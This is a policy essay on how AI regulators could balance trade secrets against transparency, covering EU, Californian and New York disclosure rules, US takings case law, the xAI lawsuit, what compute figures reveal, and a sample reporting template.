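Commercial information becomes less valuable with age, so delaying publication may be enough to protect it. A rival could use the compute figure for a current model to judge how efficiently its developer trains, but the figure is much less useful once the developer has replaced that model twice. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards remains a security risk until somebody fixes the weakness. Hazardous content may never become safe to publish, whether or not the developer has any commercial interest in it. If a test asks how to make a virus spread more easily, the correct answer will be just as dangerous in five years.

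A model's compute total in FLOP doesn't help anyone steal the model or build a weapon, so a developer needs a commercial reason to withhold the figure. But the regulator should refuse to publish the answers to a biological weapons test, even if the developer agrees.

### What the European rules protect

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. According to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary to assess risks and exercise their powers. They must protect the data and delete them once they no longer need them.

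The duty to delete data could make it harder for an AI regulator to publish figures over time, as bank regulators do. The Basel Committee can show how scores have changed since 2014 because it keeps the old figures. To do the same, an AI regulator would have to make long-term comparison a stated purpose of its data collection, or publish the figures in some form before deleting them.

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 unfairly favours companies, because regulators may disclose information only if "strictly necessary", while a company can often block access simply by claiming confidentiality. The first point seems to misread the article, which uses those words to limit what authorities request, not what they publish. The second is harder to dismiss, because Article 78 doesn't say how a company must prove that something is secret.

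The European Commission's regulation of July 2026 fills this gap for proceedings that may lead to a fine. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every redaction. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a real secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. It must first give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week. These rules don't cover ordinary reporting, but a reporting template could include fields for the same explanations.

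The trade-secret proviso in Article 52(6) can hardly justify omitting a model already on sale from the public list of systemic-risk models, because the model's name is public. The proviso matters more for a model still in training, whose existence may be secret, and for any details the Commission might add to the list, such as compute.

### What California and New York let developers redact

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The developer decides first what to redact, but it must describe each redaction and give the reason, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an official who doubts a redaction can ask for the original.

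Reports to the state have stronger protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request. Before officials share a report with the legislature or other agencies, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

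The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 allowed redactions on similar grounds and to protect the privacy of employees and customers. Lawmakers later rewrote the act to follow SB 53 more closely, so its current rule is probably much the same as California's. New York's general Freedom of Information Law also lets agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position.

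Neither state's redaction rule affects training compute, because neither state asks developers to publish it.

### Can a government force disclosure?

The US Supreme Court considered this question in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on them. It argued that if the agency disclosed the data, or used them to assess rivals' products, the government would be taking Monsanto's property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes.

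The court agreed that a trade secret can be property, but whether Monsanto could claim compensation depended on what protection the law guaranteed when the company submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
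| From October 1978 | The agency could disclose safety data | No |

From 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell its products. The court allowed disclosure even for the middle period and left the company to claim compensation afterwards.

An AI regulator should therefore decide what it will publish before it collects any data. If it promises confidentiality and later decides to publish, American developers could claim compensation for the data they submitted while the promise was in force.

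The Supreme Court limited this reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). It held that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property, and distinguished raisins from hazardous pesticides. No court has settled whether an advanced AI model is more like raisins or hazardous pesticides in this respect.

A current case tests how far disclosure rules for AI can go. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data contain personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Developers may give the number of data points as a range.

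Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, takes its trade secrets, and is too vague. California answers that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. This is a strong reply, because the summaries can be very general. OpenAI's, for example, groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, such as public material and data from partners.

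On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of its case (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*), though one asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still have to publish the summaries.

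In a climate case on 9 November, the same appeals court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it temporarily blocked a requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, and a separate law on reporting climate-related risks, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026).

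If the court applied the same reasoning to AI indicators, California could probably defend a duty to publish training compute or a developer's own customer numbers, because these describe the developer's business. California would have more difficulty making a developer report how many businesses use its model through an accounting firm's software. A duty to publish the developer's opinion of catastrophic risks might also be open to legal challenge.

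### Where the Commission drew the line on training data

The EU has already decided how much developers should reveal about their training data. Under the AI Act, authorities get confidential documentation, companies that build on a model get technical information, and the public gets a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content (Margoni and King, 2026). The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

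In July 2025 the Commission published a template for this summary. It asks for more detail about some sources than others.

| Subject | What the public summary contains |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion |
| Large public datasets | Their names |
| Websites the developer copied | The top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies |
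| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences, but not the terms |
| User data | Which of the developer's services the data came from |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models produced the data |

A newspaper can use the summary to check whether its website was among the largest sources, while a rival who reads the same list can't tell how much of each site the developer kept or how it mixed the sources. The ranges for the amount of text reveal even less. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom, and a model trained on 15 trillion tokens falls into the same range as one trained on 40 trillion.

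### What a compute figure gives away

Training compute seems to reveal nothing about data, but a rival can combine it with other figures. Suppose a dense model is known to have 400 billion parameters, or 4 × 10^11, and a regulator publishes its training compute as 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The rival can rearrange the compute formula to find the number of training tokens:

(3.6 × 10^25) ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^11) = 1.5 × 10^13, or 15 trillion

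The rival now knows that the developer used about 37 training tokens per parameter. It can copy this ratio of data to model size without paying for the experiments that led to it.

If the regulator publishes only the range from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the same calculation gives anything from 4 to 42 trillion tokens. But if the developer's public data summary puts the amount of text above 10 trillion tokens, the rival can narrow the range to between 10 and 42 trillion. A regulator therefore has to check what all the public figures reveal together, including those that other laws require.

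The calculation is less reliable for models that use a lot of reinforcement learning. If a third of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP went into that stage, the original training used only about 10 trillion tokens, and the rival's estimate of 15 trillion is 50% too high. The rival also needs to know the number of parameters. With 200 billion parameters instead of 400 billion, the same compute would be enough for 30 trillion tokens.

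### Ways to publish less than the exact figure

Ranges are one of several methods a regulator could use.

| Method | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The rough size of the figure | Hides differences between models in the same range |
| Delay | The exact figure, perhaps two years later | Comes too late for decisions about current models |
| Sector total | How fast the industry is growing | Can expose individual firms if only a few report |
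| Yes or no on each threshold | Which duties apply | Doesn't show how far a model is from the threshold |
| Summary with reasoned redactions | Most of the context, and why details are missing | Somebody has to check the reasons |
| Full data for the supervisor only | Nothing | Outsiders can't check the supervisor's work |

Some of these methods overlap. If a regulator announces that a model is above the EU's compute threshold and below California's, it has in effect published a range for its training compute, from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

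Publishing sector totals could reveal more about individual companies in AI than it does in banking. Bank regulators publish these totals, which serve as denominators, every year without trouble, but the banking sample has more than 75 members and their individual figures are already public. Far fewer companies train the most advanced AI models.

Suppose five developers report 6, 5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the regulator publishes only the total of 12 × 10^25. The second-largest developer subtracts its own figure:

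12 − 5 = 7

The second-largest developer can therefore work out that its main rival used at most 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 17% above the true figure of 6 × 10^25. The Commission allows developers a larger error in their own estimates. If the second-largest developer also guesses that the three small firms used 10^25 between them, it gets the exact figure.

Statistics offices face this problem in industries with few companies, and they often withhold a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure too closely. Publishing totals repeatedly can also reveal a single company's figure. If four developers report the same compute as the year before and a fifth joins them, the increase in the total is the fifth developer's compute.

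### What developers publish unprompted

Companies already decide how much to reveal. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers of general-purpose models on 100 items of information. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies scored an average of 41, down from 58 in 2024.

| Group | Companies, with some individual scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
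| Top | IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs (66) | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek (32), Meta, Alibaba (26) | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | 15 |

Mistral's score fell by 37 points in a year, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. The fall in the average probably overstates the change, because the researchers replaced many of the items, made several harder to satisfy and added low-scoring companies. But companies also became less willing to take part. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

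Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about topics such as training compute and how their models were used after release. Companies published more about their evaluations, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI received no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, so a rival could not easily use a compute figure to calculate how many tokens they trained on. Developers of open-weight models are more exposed, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but they can still keep their training data secret. None of the 16 notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with a full account of its training data.

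Legal requirements can make companies disclose information they don't volunteer. At the time of the Index, xAI shared nothing about the data behind its models, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The company has since published the summary that California requires, but it names only broad groups of sources.

### Is publication worth the cost?

As with banks, the main benefit of publication is that outsiders can check the regulator's work. A developer's own engineers may also notice that a published figure is wrong, whereas they might never see a confidential return. Standard figures would let customers and researchers compare models without relying on what each company chooses to announce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that the companies building AI systems shouldn't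 also decide what the public learns about them.

Developers worry most about copying. In its appeal, xAI says that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible for a list of unusual datasets, but much less so for a compute range that spans a factor of ten. IBM's high score is weak evidence on this question, because IBM mainly serves businesses and doesn't compete for the most capable model.

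Publishing test results can also create security risks. A detailed comparison of models' hacking abilities would help criminals choose one, and a list of failed safeguards would show them which weaknesses to try first. Publishing the exact test questions would make the tests easier for developers to game. Keeping compute figures secret does little to prevent gaming, because developers can already read the thresholds in the law.

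Publishing exact figures causes most of the commercial harm and isn't needed for most of the benefits. A regulator can add detail later but can't withdraw what it has published, so it makes sense to start with ranges and verdicts. The Monsanto ruling suggests that if the regulator may release exact figures later, it should say so from the start.

### A sample template

The table shows how a regulator could divide a return on one released model. As with banks, the supervisor would receive the detail, and the public would see a shorter version of the same form.

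| Item | To the supervisor | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, model version, training and release dates | Developer, model version and release date |
| Reason for designation | Full reasoning and evidence | The criterion that the model met |
| Training compute | Estimate to two significant figures, with the method | Range at release; the estimate two years later |
| Breakdown of compute | Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and data generation | Nothing |
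| Evidence for compute | Chip-hours, invoices and scheduler logs | Who checked the figure, and how thoroughly |
| Parameters and training tokens | Both figures | The range for text in the EU data summary |
| Business users in the EU | Number, date and counting rule | Whether there are at least 10,000 |
| End-users in the EU | Number for each model and service | Rounded total for each service |
| API customers | The largest customers and their own user numbers | Nothing |
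| Test conditions | Test version, harness, attempts, scoring rule, model version and date | The same, without secret questions |
| General capability tests | All scores, including repeated runs | Highest score and score on the standard harness, with uncertainty |
| Dangerous capability tests | Scores, answers and comparisons with experts | Above the threshold, below it or inconclusive |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Full description | A summary once the developer has fixed them |
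| Redactions | Original text and detailed justification | The reason (commercial, security or hazardous content) and a short description |
| Corrections | Old and new values, with an explanation | Date and any change to the public entry |

Rivals could at first tell from the public entries only that the model with 400 billion parameters was trained on between 10 and 42 trillion tokens. After two years, the exact compute would be published, and they could calculate that the number was about 15 trillion. If the developer could show that this number was still valuable, the regulator could extend the delay for that row and publish the reason.
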